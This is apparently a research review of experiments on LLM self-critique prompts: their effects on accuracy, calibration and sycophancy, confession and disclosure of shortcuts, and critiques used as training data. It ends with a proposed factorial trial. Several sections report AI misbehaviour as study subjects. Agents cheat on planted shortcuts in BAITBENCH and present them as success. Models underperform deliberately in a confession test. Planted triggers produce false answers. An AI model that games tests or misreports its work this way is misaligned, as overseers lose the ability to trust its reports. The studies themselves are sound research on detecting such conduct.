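| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. The standard errors were about 0.006, so the first three prompts could have true benefits of up to about 0.02. With self-critique, the models' forecasts were on average 16.5 points from 50 percent, compared with 13.4 under the control, so self-critique didn't make the models more cautious.

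Three prompts helped in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models, and two of them were about how often similar events had happened. Those two direct the model to a particular kind of evidence rather than only asking it to doubt itself. But the advantage did not hold in the main analysis or in a second study, which combined the better prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. In the second study, a five-step scaffold written by expert human forecasters made the models' forecasts significantly worse.

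This is fair evidence against large benefits from popular scaffolds, at least in these older models. But it concerns prompts for a first forecast, and the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so a prompt that improved one and harmed the other could appear to have no effect.

### Passes and length are never both equal

None of these studies compares a generic reflection prompt with named steps while keeping both the number of passes and the length of the replies equal. Mei's team comes closest, with the same number of passes and instructions of almost the same length, but didn't control how much the models wrote. That matters because they also found that longer reasoning changes calibration by itself.

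An older study, *Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), addressed part of the problem. It compared a vote over 20 independent answers with a vote over 10 answers that used 19 calls, with the extra calls used to reflect on why the answers disagreed. Confidence was measured as the share of votes. Reflection cut GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.081 to 0.039 on school maths and from 0.044 to 0.042 on a second set of maths problems. Reflection therefore improved calibration beyond the effect of more calls, at least on the first set, but the calls could differ in length, and the study had no plain "reconsider" condition.

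The effect of a prompt's tone is also hard to separate from the effect of its content. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SteerConf, a method that shifts a model's stated confidence by wording the request more cautiously or more boldly. "Identify the flaws" sounds more doubtful than "think about the reasoning", so it may lower stated confidence through tone alone.

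Feedback about past results gives a model information that tone and extra text can't. In *REHEARSE* (2025), a model answers a series of questions, states its confidence and sees a score that rewards honest probabilities. Later prompts then include a summary of that record, which shows the model how often its earlier confidence was misplaced. It can't learn this by rereading its current answer. In the best cases, the ECE fell by 0.727 and the AUROC rose by 0.133.

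## Whether named steps make answers more honest

An honest model reports what its evidence supports and discloses any gaps in that evidence and any shortcuts it took. A step such as "list any shortcuts you took" could therefore make answers more honest without correcting any errors in them. It could also lead a model to report shortcuts it didn't take.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

To tell a lie from a sincere error, researchers need to know what a model believes as well as what it answers. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) separately measured models' belief in their answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief was only 0.05 to 0.12 when models stated falsehoods under instruction, but 0.45 to 0.87 when a planted trigger set off false answers, which looks more like sincere error.

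Admitting ignorance is easier to test, because a researcher can offer the option to abstain. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, gave a small Qwen model this option on trivia questions it had already answered twice. The model abstained on 94 percent of the questions it had got wrong both times, but also on 62 percent of those it had got right both times. The first figure alone would make the model look very honest about its limits.

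To measure disclosure, researchers need tasks on which they can check what the model did. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, and counted how often it admitted a failed attempt. They trained the same small model 20 times, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. Across those runs, the solve rate stayed between 34 and 49 percent while the admission rate ranged from 26 to 90 percent, so accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of honesty.

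A full test also needs cases where the model has nothing to admit. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B answered 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions by confessing to four traits that nobody had trained it to have. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. One of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so a few of these confessions may have been true.

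### What "Are you sure?" does to right and wrong answers

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2024, published at ACL 2025), Zhang, Qiu and colleagues asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell in all seven models they tested, five of which appear here.

| Model | Accuracy before, after (%) | Right answers changed (%) | Wrong answers changed (%) |
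|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1, 79.2 | 11.3 | 29 |
| o1-preview | 83.6, 78.7 | 13.2 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.6, 62.5 | 34.0 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6, 49.2 | 58.8 | 68 |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5, 52.8 | 26.5 | 20 |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other figures if every reply was a yes or a no, because any changed answer is then the opposite one. A model that checked its work would change many wrong answers and few right ones. Llama-3.1-8B changed most of both, and Llama-2-7B changed right answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-4o was more selective, but it started with five right answers for every wrong one, so it still lost accuracy.

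Over ten rounds of the same question, GPT-3.5-turbo also changed its answer more than six times on 81.3 percent of the items. The researchers then measured how strongly each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer. They found nearly the same pattern after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong," so the model apparently processed the question as a denial.

Zhang's team also measured how much each part of the conversation contributed to the final answer by removing it and seeing how the probability of that answer changed. When a model gave up a right answer, the follow-up prompt usually contributed more than the original question did, a pattern the team calls prompt bias. GPT-4o changed 11.3 percent of its right answers after the follow-up prompt alone, but only 6.0 percent when the team repeated the question after the prompt, which added no named steps. By the same calculation as in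 the table, it still corrected about 29 percent of its wrong answers, no fewer than without the repetition.

Fine-tuning on a few examples in which the model keeps a right answer stopped both models from abandoning right answers. GPT-4o still corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers, but Llama-3.1-8B corrected only about 2 percent, having mostly learned to keep its answers whether they were right or wrong.

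### Social pressure or a request to check

Sycophancy is agreement with the user against the evidence. A generic reflection prompt can cause it if the model treats the prompt as a sign that the user is displeased. Zhang's experiment can't distinguish sycophancy from the ordinary variation between a model's repeated answers, because it had no condition that asked the model to answer again without expressing doubt.

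In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed the same conversation to eleven recent commercial models with one line from the user and, as a control, without it. They asked for a final answer both times. On 240 moral questions, models changed their verdict 12 to 13 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion. Saying that the answer was not right added 7.5 to 8.8 points, while "Are you sure?" and two insults added only 1.8 to 2.9. Current models evidently change their answers much less often than those of 2024 when a user merely expresses doubt, at least on moral questions.

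Six of the models also did long arithmetic problems, where a changed answer can be right or wrong. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical work in 15 percent of its second replies. Under most of the politely worded challenges and opinions, that rose to 70 to 91 percent, and those replies usually ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without recalculating. Disagreement from a fairly confident user worked as pressure, and Haiku was 16.5 points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. "Are you sure?" worked as a request to check, and Haiku was 17.5 points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

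A model's revised answer depends heavily on whether the user suggests one. Tran found that small models followed an answer the user stated, right or wrong, while a request to answer again repaired almost no errors. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) added a suggested answer to an otherwise identical objection, and models switched to that answer 14 to 49 points more often. Self-critique prompts rarely suggest an answer, so sycophancy tests that do suggest one probably overstate the risk of asking a model to reconsider.

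Neutral wording does not always help. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) recommended removing phrases such as "find problems" and reported that neutral prompts improved accuracy in every model it tested. Zhang's team chose the prompt "Are you sure?" because of that advice, but accuracy fell.

The space for a reply may matter more than named steps. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models can't finish reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer. When models have room to reason, the two become distinct and self-correction is the larger effect. A scaffold could therefore reduce sycophancy just by making the reply longer.

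### More admissions without better discrimination

Suppose a developer has 200 programs written by a coding model. In 100 of them, the model took a hidden shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. The other 100 contain no shortcuts. The developer tries a generic reflection prompt and then a named step, "disclose any shortcut you took".

| | Generic prompt | Named step |
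|---|---|---|
| True admissions, of 100 with a shortcut | 40 | 60 |
| False admissions, of 100 without | 5 | 25 |
| Gap between the two rates | 35 points | 35 points |
| Share of admissions that are true | 89% | 71% |

The named step raised admissions by 20 points on programs with shortcuts, but it raised false admissions by just as much, and each of those is an untrue account of what the model did. The model therefore became more likely to confess but no better at telling the two kinds of program apart. If the developer had tested only the programs with shortcuts, the result would have looked like a 20-point gain in honesty.

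The named step may even have made the model worse at telling the two kinds of program apart. Assume that the model confesses whenever a suspicion score passes some threshold, and that the scores follow bell curves of the same width for both kinds. Lowering the threshold from its level under the generic prompt until the model confessed on 25 clean programs would then yield about 76 true admissions, but the named step yielded only 60.

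False admissions matter more when shortcuts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 programs contain a shortcut, the generic prompt yields 20 true admissions and about 48 false ones, while the named step yields 30 and about 238. With the named step, the developer finds ten more shortcuts but has to investigate 190 more clean programs. The extra work could be worthwhile for hospital software, but probably not for a weekend project.

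### The few experiments on named disclosure

No published experiment appears to compare a named disclosure step with a generic reflection prompt on the same saved answers while counting both true and false admissions. The closest is *BAITBENCH* (2026), which gave agents machine-learning tasks containing an optional planted shortcut. It compared a baseline prompt with a "validity prompt" across 552 pairs of runs, matched by model, task, dataset size and random seed.

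Agents cheated under both prompts in 282 pairs of runs, only under the baseline prompt in 55, and only under the validity prompt in 27. In 238 of the 282 pairs, the researchers could also compare how the agents described the shortcut. The share of runs that explicitly recognised it as invalid rose from 9.7 percent under the baseline prompt to 26.5 percent under the validity prompt. The share that recognised the shortcut but presented it as success fell from 55.5 to 36.6 percent.

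So a targeted prompt can change what an agent acknowledges more than what it does. But every run in that last comparison contained cheating, so the figures correspond only to the first row of the invented table. The prompt could also influence the agents while they worked, and the baseline didn't ask them to reflect. The result therefore doesn't show that a named step works better than "reconsider".

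Feng's team found that the form of a reply can prompt an admission too. They stopped the small model after a failed attempt and inserted the paragraph break that came before failure reports in its training. Admissions became more frequent and more consistent between training runs. Adding a message that a verifier had found the answer wrong did not make them any more consistent. Supplying the first words of a report had a larger effect. A heading such as "Shortcuts taken" might work the same way, by getting the model to start confessing rather than look for something to confess. These tests also covered only failures.

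Naming the fault in a prompt has had mixed results against sycophancy. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) told models "Do not be sycophantic", which left sycophancy largely unchanged and increased it in some models. *FIGS* (2026) used a fuller system prompt, with rules for holding a position under pressure and guidance on when to be warm. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4 to 8.2 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 24.9. The detailed guidance may have helped, but the two studies used different tests and models. A stricter prompt in *FIGS* reduced sycophancy further, but models given it withheld validation from users who deserved it in 8 to 42 percent of cases.

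A similar trade-off appears when other speakers press a model to agree with them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compared six methods, including a reflection prompt. Methods that made models resist peers who were wrong also made them less receptive to peers who were right, even when an instruction was written to avoid this. Models did better where they could check the answer.

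### Instructions that name a bias

Moral self-correction uses self-critique prompts to remove stereotypes or toxic language from a model's answers. Much of this research uses questions that don't give enough information to answer. For example, a Hindu and a Mormon visit a farm, and the model must say which of them was looking for an animal to sacrifice. The right answer is "unknown", so the test measures whether the model limits its answer to what the evidence supports.

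*Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) tested a sentence telling the model to be unbiased and not rely on stereotypes. It also tested a structured critique in which the model scored how coherent, comprehensive and objective its reasoning was, then revised it if the score wasn't perfect. The table shows the percentage of 2,118 questions that each model answered with "unknown".

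| Procedure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer | 45.4 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| With the bias sentence | 58.7 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| With the critique | 52.7 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| With both | 62.1 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| Bias sentence, no reasoning or critique | 65.3 | 91.1 | 89.4 |

The effects of the sentence and the critique overlap, like those of the skills in RESiLIENT. In GPT-4o-mini, the sentence added 8.9 points on its own but only 2.1 on top of the critique. A single call with the sentence and no written reasoning did nearly as well as the full procedure, and in GPT-3.5 it did better. Naming the bias in the first prompt is therefore an alternative to a scaffold that uses less compute. However, the experiment doesn't compare naming a bias with making a general request, because the "objective" part of the critique also mentions stereotypes and no condition used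 a plain request to reconsider.

The test has the same gap as the studies of admissions. "Unknown" was the right answer to every question, so a model that always gave it would score 100 percent. The original benchmark also includes versions of the questions with enough information to identify the person, which would expose such a model, but the test omits them.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Moral Self-correction An Innate Capability of Large Language Models?*, found that an instruction naming the bias raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's share of unbiased answers in all 11 categories of stereotype, for example from 59 to 87 percent on age. Yet in most of their tests, self-correction did not make the model better at telling desirable outputs from undesirable ones, and it sometimes made it worse. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*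 (2025) offers a possible reason. Such prompts shift a model's internal state in a consistent direction, and applying the shift directly changes behaviour even more than the prompt does. A model could become less biased in this way without inspecting its answer.

### Confessions after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a structured disclosure prompt combined with training. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message requests a report. The model lists every instruction and objective its answer should have met, analyses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and the report does not affect the answer's reward.

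In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences but got the lengths wrong, which could fool a judge bad at counting. It wrote in its confession that it had missed the word counts.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI counts this as a share of all cases, not of violations, so if the model broke instructions in 20 percent of cases, it would have left 22 percent of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most misses to genuine confusion, such as a mistake the model hadn't noticed, and a disclosure step can't make a model admit something it doesn't know.

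The effect of training is the best documented. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. When it had not misbehaved, its reports changed little, and most were already correct. This is an improvement in discrimination, unlike the one in the invented example. Part of the improvement came from the model definitely admitting failures where it had previously answered "unsure", and results varied between tests. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the trained model seemed to do worse, mainly because it admitted giving wrong answers without saying why.

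It is less clear how much the separate channel contributes. The model can confess there without lowering the reward for its answer, but it had the channel both before and after training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the channel's effect. OpenAI also trained a control model without the channel, but the announcement gives no results for that model.

Anantaprayoon's team provides some indirect evidence about separation without training. On the farm question, GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu, then gave its own reasoning full marks in the same conversation. A second copy of the model, working outside that conversation, gave the reasoning zero. Across all the questions, using a second copy as the critic raised the score from 90.1 to 93.5 percent. But a confession needs access to what the model did, and a second copy has only the transcript. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the weights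 instead. It trains an honest persona in an add-on that is switched off while the main model answers, so the honesty training can't alter those answers.

How a model is questioned affects what it confesses. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), confession rates for 14 models with planted quirks varied greatly between three ways of questioning them. A control model with no planted quirk also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, whose details came largely from the question. A critique step that names a particular shortcut could therefore supply the details of a false confession. Steps that name too few shortcuts could leave real ones unreported, since Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly only to what someone thought to ask about.

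## Whether structure matters when critiques become training data

Developers also have a model criticise and revise thousands of answers, then train that model or another one on the results. This could change how much the steps of a critique matter. Suppose a step improves one revision in a hundred. A developer who compared two prompts on 200 questions would probably miss the effect. In a training set of 700,000 revisions, the same step would improve 7,000 examples, all pushing the model in roughly the same direction. But many methods keep only the revised answers, in which case a step matters only if it changed those answers.

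### Revisions with and without a written critique

The best-known method of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave a model requests designed to draw out harmful answers, told it to identify specific ways its answer was harmful, and then told it to rewrite the answer without the harm. Each pair of instructions expressed one of 16 principles, chosen at random. Four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 requests produced about 730,000 revisions. The team fine-tuned a model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers, but not on the critiques.

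The team also had models revise directly, without writing a critique first. A separate model, trained on human judgements of harmlessness, scored both kinds of revision. Writing critiques improved the scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, although revisions with critiques always scored slightly higher. The critiques from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. The comparison shows that a large model gained little from writing a critique, but it doesn't show that naming the faults was useless, because the rewriting instruction already listed the faults to remove, such as racist or dangerous content.

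The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness either. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to make the revisions more varied, which helps in later training, but they did not measure this.

Both ablations scored the revisions, not the models trained on them, so they don't settle whether structure matters in training. Training could enlarge or erase the small, consistent lead that critiqued revisions had in large models. More relevant evidence comes from a second stage of the project, in which a judge model chose the less harmful of two answers and its choices guided further training. The trained models seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful when the judge reasoned step by step than when it chose directly. However, the two judges were also different models, so the written reasoning may not explain the difference.

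Later work shows how training can magnify a small flaw. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model. The attack success rate fell from 71 to 42 percent, and the score on a test of helpful conversation fell by 9.8 percent. The trained model also ended some replies by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in many of the revisions, which would have been a minor flaw in any single answer. The study did not test a version without critiques. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) replaced the old principles with statements about what benefits humanity, but the researchers chose the wording somewhat arbitrarily and did not try to optimise it.

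Developers still write detailed scaffolds to produce training data. The prompt in *R2-Write* (2026) makes a model go through each problem in a draft, explain why it is a problem, say how to fix it, and supply the replacement text. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, includes a rare test of one such structural choice after training. It compares two versions trained on the same examples from the same base model, one that learned to diagnose a paper's weaknesses and plan revisions as separate tasks and one that learned both as a single task. Separating the tasks raised the overall score for revision plans by 0.42 points and the score for how well each suggestion matched the weakness by 0.35. This is fair evidence that dividing diagnosis from repair can help a model learn, but the training data drew on authors' replies to their reviewers, which a self-critique lacks.

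### Reflections from the right problem and the wrong one

*SRPO* has the most direct control experiment on what a model learns from its own reflections. The model, Qwen3-8B, attempts a problem and finds out how the attempt went. It then writes a reflection of two to five bullet points, with a diagnosis and some advice. The training program puts the reflection in front of the original problem and uses the same model, now with the advice in view, as a teacher. The student is the model without the reflection. The student writes a new answer, and the teacher grades each token:

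reward = log(probability with the reflection) − log(probability without it)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the reward is about 0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. Training makes rewarded tokens more likely, so the model learns to answer as though it had read the reflection. In the final test it gets no reflection and answers once, so the scores measure first answers, not revisions.

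The researchers then varied the teacher's input. They tested the trained models on AIME 2024 and on WebShop, a set of shopping tasks on a simulated website.

| What the teacher read before the problem | Average tokens | AIME 2024 (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on the same problem | 92 | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Fixed generic advice | 85 | 67.8 | 57.2 |
| Only whether the attempt was right | 12 | 67.2 | 56.8 |
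| Reflection on the same problem, sentences shuffled | 92 | 66.8 | 56.1 |
| Reflection on a different problem | 92 | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| Reflection on the same problem, words shuffled | 92 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| No reflection | 0 | 65.8 | 54.2 |

The researchers swapped reflections between problems only if their lengths differed by no more than 10 percent, so the teacher read about the same amount of text. The same model had written both reflections in the same way, so the style and format also stayed the same. On AIME, a reflection from the wrong problem raised the score by 0.7 points over no reflection, while one from the right problem raised it by 7.5.

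So the content of the reflections had to fit the problem. The generic advice told the model to verify each step, check boundary conditions and make sure it had answered the question. Many scaffolds give similar instructions, but here they raised scores by only 2 points on AIME and 3 on WebShop. AIME has only 30 problems, so a 7.5-point difference is little more than two problems. But all seven conditions rank in the same order on WebShop, which has 12,087 tasks, so the lead of the matching reflections is unlikely to be luck.

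The experiment did not test the individual steps of the reflection prompt. The researchers used the same structured prompt for every reflection, and a bare "reflect on this attempt" might have produced equally specific ones. The closest comparison was a version with more than ten points per reflection, which scored 70.0 percent on AIME. That result is a reason to keep reflections short, but it doesn't favour any particular step.

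Some results are also hard to explain. Shuffling the sentences of a good reflection removed most of its benefit, even though a few bullet points contain nearly the same information in any order. Training with no reflection also raised the model's AIME score by about 21 points, from 45.0 percent. By the formula above, a teacher that is given nothing extra is the same as the student, so its rewards should be close to zero. The model must have learned in some other way, perhaps through the retry.

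The model also had outside help with its reflections. In the paper's worked example, the prompt gives the model the correct answer and asks for a tip that does not reveal it. The question is how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the correct option is zero, presumably because they melt. In its tip, the model still counts 20 cubes and assumes they stay in the pan. This tip would lead a reader to the wrong option, although the paper presents it as a reflection that corrects a mistake. Another reflection calculates the final area of a triangle, which gives the solution away, much as some of Renze and Guven's reflections did. The researchers found no overlap between the AIME problems and the training data, so such hints can't have leaked test answers. But the result is about learning from hindsight rather than intrinsic self-correction.

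Li, Cao and colleagues seem to contradict it in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), where they conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 reasoning transcripts from a model that reflects and backtracks, then repeated the training with damaged transcripts. The intact transcripts raised average accuracy on four sets of maths problems from 56.7 to 66.3 percent. Transcripts that ended in wrong answers still raised it to 63.1 percent, and transcripts with every sentence containing words such as "wait" removed raised it to 63.0. The word that prompts a finished model to correct itself is therefore not essential in training data. When they shuffled all the reasoning steps, accuracy was 56.1 percent, no better than with no training.

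Li and colleagues use "structure" to mean that each step follows from the last, not that the step has a name. Their finding agrees with the shuffled-sentence result in *SRPO*. Their damaged transcripts still addressed the right problem, unlike the swapped reflections, and content did matter when the damage was severe enough. Replacing every digit at random reduced accuracy to 2.7 percent. Neither study gives a reason to prefer one list of named steps to another.

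### Rewarding the reflection itself

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) trained models to write useful reflections without specifying what a good reflection looks like. When a model failed a task, it wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong and tried again. If the second attempt succeeded, the training rewarded only the reflection's tokens. The tasks were calls to software functions and number puzzles, such as combining 4, 73, 4 and 23 to make 76. The table averages the published results across the models the team trained, which had at most 8 billion parameters.

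| Average accuracy (%) | First try, before training | After reflection, before training | First try, after training | After reflection, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, four models | 52.9 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 65.3 |
| Number puzzles, six models | 14.6 | 19.4 | 26.9 | 35.5 |

The models got better at recovering from failure, with the error correction rate rising from about 7 to 12 percent on function calls and from about 6 to 12 percent on puzzles. First answers improved more, by 7.8 points on function calls and 12.3 on puzzles, although the training never rewarded them directly. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect helps a model reason in general. But the smallest Qwen model, which went from 6.0 to 34.9 percent on its first try at the puzzles, may mostly have learned the rules.

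This study does not isolate the effect of structure, because it used one generic reflection prompt for each task, with no named steps, and never had the model retry without reflecting. It does show that a model can learn a useful form of reflection without being given one. After training, the models' reflections were shorter, clearer and more general, which seems to conflict with the failure of generic advice in *SRPO*. This may be because every number puzzle has the same rules, so a general reminder applies to all of them, whereas two competition problems may have nothing in common.

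In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) include an ablation that looks more like a dismantling trial. They ran nine models in 557 simulated environments whose tools sometimes failed, and compared successful and failed runs at the same task. From these comparisons they extracted 1,170 rules, each linking a bad pattern of behaviour to a remedy. They then used the rules to create three kinds of training example for Qwen3-8B. In self-reflection, the model is given the rule and resumes just before its first mistake. In skill recovery, it is given the rule and starts the task again. In user correction, a simulated user tells it what to fix. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, they used the rules to grade individual tokens, roughly as in *SRPO*.

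| Training | Customer-service tasks with noise | Everyday-service tasks with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 4.4 |
| Full method | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Without self-reflection examples | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| Without skill-recovery examples | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| Without user-correction examples | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Without token grading from the rules | 43.7 | 9.5 |

Self-reflection examples contributed most on both tests. But they are a type of training data, not a step in a critique, and removing them apparently also left the model with fewer examples to learn from. Removing any single component reduced the full method's 25.7-point gain on the first test by at most 4.6 points. As in therapy, the components could overlap, or most of the benefit could come from what all the versions share, including ordinary successful runs and reinforcement learning.

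### Models that already check themselves

Reasoning models often review their work without being prompted to. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this review in 3,427 maths transcripts from each of eight reasoning models. They counted everything after the point where a model first reached an answer as reflection. More than 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

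The team then tested whether such reflection is useful as training data. They cut transcripts off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained two smaller models on each version. Every version had the same number of tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only about half as many questions as the one with the least. Its models were still 4.05 points more accurate. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better correction for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated reflection shows the model several ways to solve the same problem.

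This supports the idea that a critique can shape a model even when it doesn't change the answer it critiques. It is weaker evidence about learning to correct mistakes, because the team chose transcripts that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. The training data therefore contained a lot of confirmation and probably little correction.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied checks throughout the reasoning, not just after the first answer. They used GPT-5 to label the steps in transcripts from four reasoning models. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the total, and all four models reflected most on the easiest set of problems. The team distinguished rethinking, where a model changes its strategy, from rechecking, where it verifies a local result such as a sum. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up roughly 40 to 58 percent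 of reflective steps, with higher shares on easier problems. About 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

The few rechecks that are necessary still matter. When the researchers interrupted every recheck with a sentence telling the model to move on, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models they tested. When they interrupted only rechecks that resembled past unnecessary ones, accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction and the reasoning was 8 or 9 percent shorter. For the selective method, they had collected about 10,000 past rechecks on older competition problems, of which GPT-5 labeled roughly 30 percent necessary. That is at least twice the share that the main analysis implies, so how often rechecking helps seems to depend on the problems or on how researchers select and label the rechecks.

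### What a scaffold could still add

A step such as "check each" asks a reasoning model to do what it already does many times per answer, so the step can't help much. In Long and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B got 95.8 percent of the easiest problems right without any intervention. By the break-even formula, another round of revision would have to fix wrong answers at about 23 times the rate at which it broke right ones to avoid lowering accuracy.

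Instructions may also fail to change how a model checks its work. Long and colleagues first considered having the model mark each recheck as it began, but found that it often did not follow instructions inside its reasoning, so they trained a separate classifier to spot the rechecks. A scaffold in the prompt might likewise change the visible answer without changing the reasoning behind it.

Revision can still help some trained models. After three rounds of revision, the *SRPO* model's score on AIME rose from 73.3 to 78.5 percent. Its average gain was 1.8 points per round, compared with 0.9 for a model given ordinary fine-tuning, so learning from reflections may make later revision more effective. But 5.2 points is between one and two problems on that exam, and the comparison did not include a vote over the same number of attempts.

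A scaffold is more likely to help if it supplies what the built-in checks lack, such as outside information, or a different method when the model has only been rechecking its arithmetic. Kang's team and Long's team measured accuracy and length, not honesty, so a model whose accuracy doesn't improve with another check might still describe its work more honestly when a prompt asks it to, particularly after confession training.

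## A trial that could settle the question

None of the experiments so far adds and removes each step of a self-critique scaffold while keeping the first answers fixed. The scaffold from the Rome example has only four steps (restate the claim, list reasons it may be wrong, check each reason, and state confidence), so a trial could test every combination.

### Sixteen versions of one prompt

Including or omitting each of four steps gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Lopes, Šipka and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned trial with the same layout for four components of an online therapy. As in the factorial trials described earlier, data from every participant contribute to the estimate for every component.

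Prompts can be tested the same way. The effect of listing is the average result of the eight versions that include it minus the average of the eight that don't. The other steps balance out because each appears in four of the eight versions with listing and four of the eight without. Every reply informs all four estimates, so a reply to the version with only "restate" and "check" counts toward the "with" average for those two steps and the "without" average for the other two.

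The model can also review the same saved answer under all 16 versions of the prompt. For each step, every question then provides eight pairs of prompts that differ only in that step.

All 16 versions of the scaffold are worth running, although running half would take less compute. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used the half-size approach, testing five changes to small language models with 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Running only half causes aliasing, which means that some effects can't be separated. With the usual choice of eight scaffold versions, an interaction between listing and checking would look the same as one between restating and stating confidence, and listing and checking are the steps most likely to interact.

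Each step also has to make sense alone. Watkins and Newbold recommend choosing components that don't depend on one another for delivery, but "check each" makes no sense without a list. "Check each fact the answer depends on" would work in every version. Scoring calibration requires a confidence number for every answer, even in versions without the confidence step, so the trial can ask for one in a separate message after the final answer. The trial then tests whether stating confidence *during* the review changes anything.

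### Reference arms

All 16 versions open with the same text, such as "Your answer may be wrong. Reconsider it and give a final answer." The version with no steps contains only this text, so it is the generic reflection prompt. The trial also has two arms outside the grid. One is a placebo that asks for the same number of sections as the scaffold, but about wording. The other has the model write as many fresh answers as the scaffold's tokens allow, then takes a vote among them.

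None of these arms supplies an error signal, so they test only half of the third view. A small extension could test the other half if the experimenter told the model which questions it got wrong, then gave it the full scaffold, the generic prompt or a fresh start on those questions. Because the extension leaves out questions the model got right, it can measure corrections but not the errors that revision introduces.

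### Outcomes to fix in advance

The trial needs five outcomes: the error correction rate, the error introduction rate, a calibration score, and the rates of true and false admissions.

Final accuracy alone can't replace the first two measures. In Huang's published totals, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich worked out that the model could have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or repaired all nine and broken 17. Recording each answer before and after revision would have shown how many it repaired and how many it broke.

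The Brier score is a reasonable measure of calibration if it is reported with the AUROC, since a prompt that lowers all confidence equally can improve the Brier score but not the AUROC. Measuring admissions requires a separate test set, perhaps 1,000 programs in which the model took a hidden shortcut and 1,000 in which it didn't, with the same closing question about shortcuts in every arm. If the model's answers under two prompts differ on 20 percent of the programs of one kind, 1,000 programs of that kind are enough to detect a 4-point difference in admissions.

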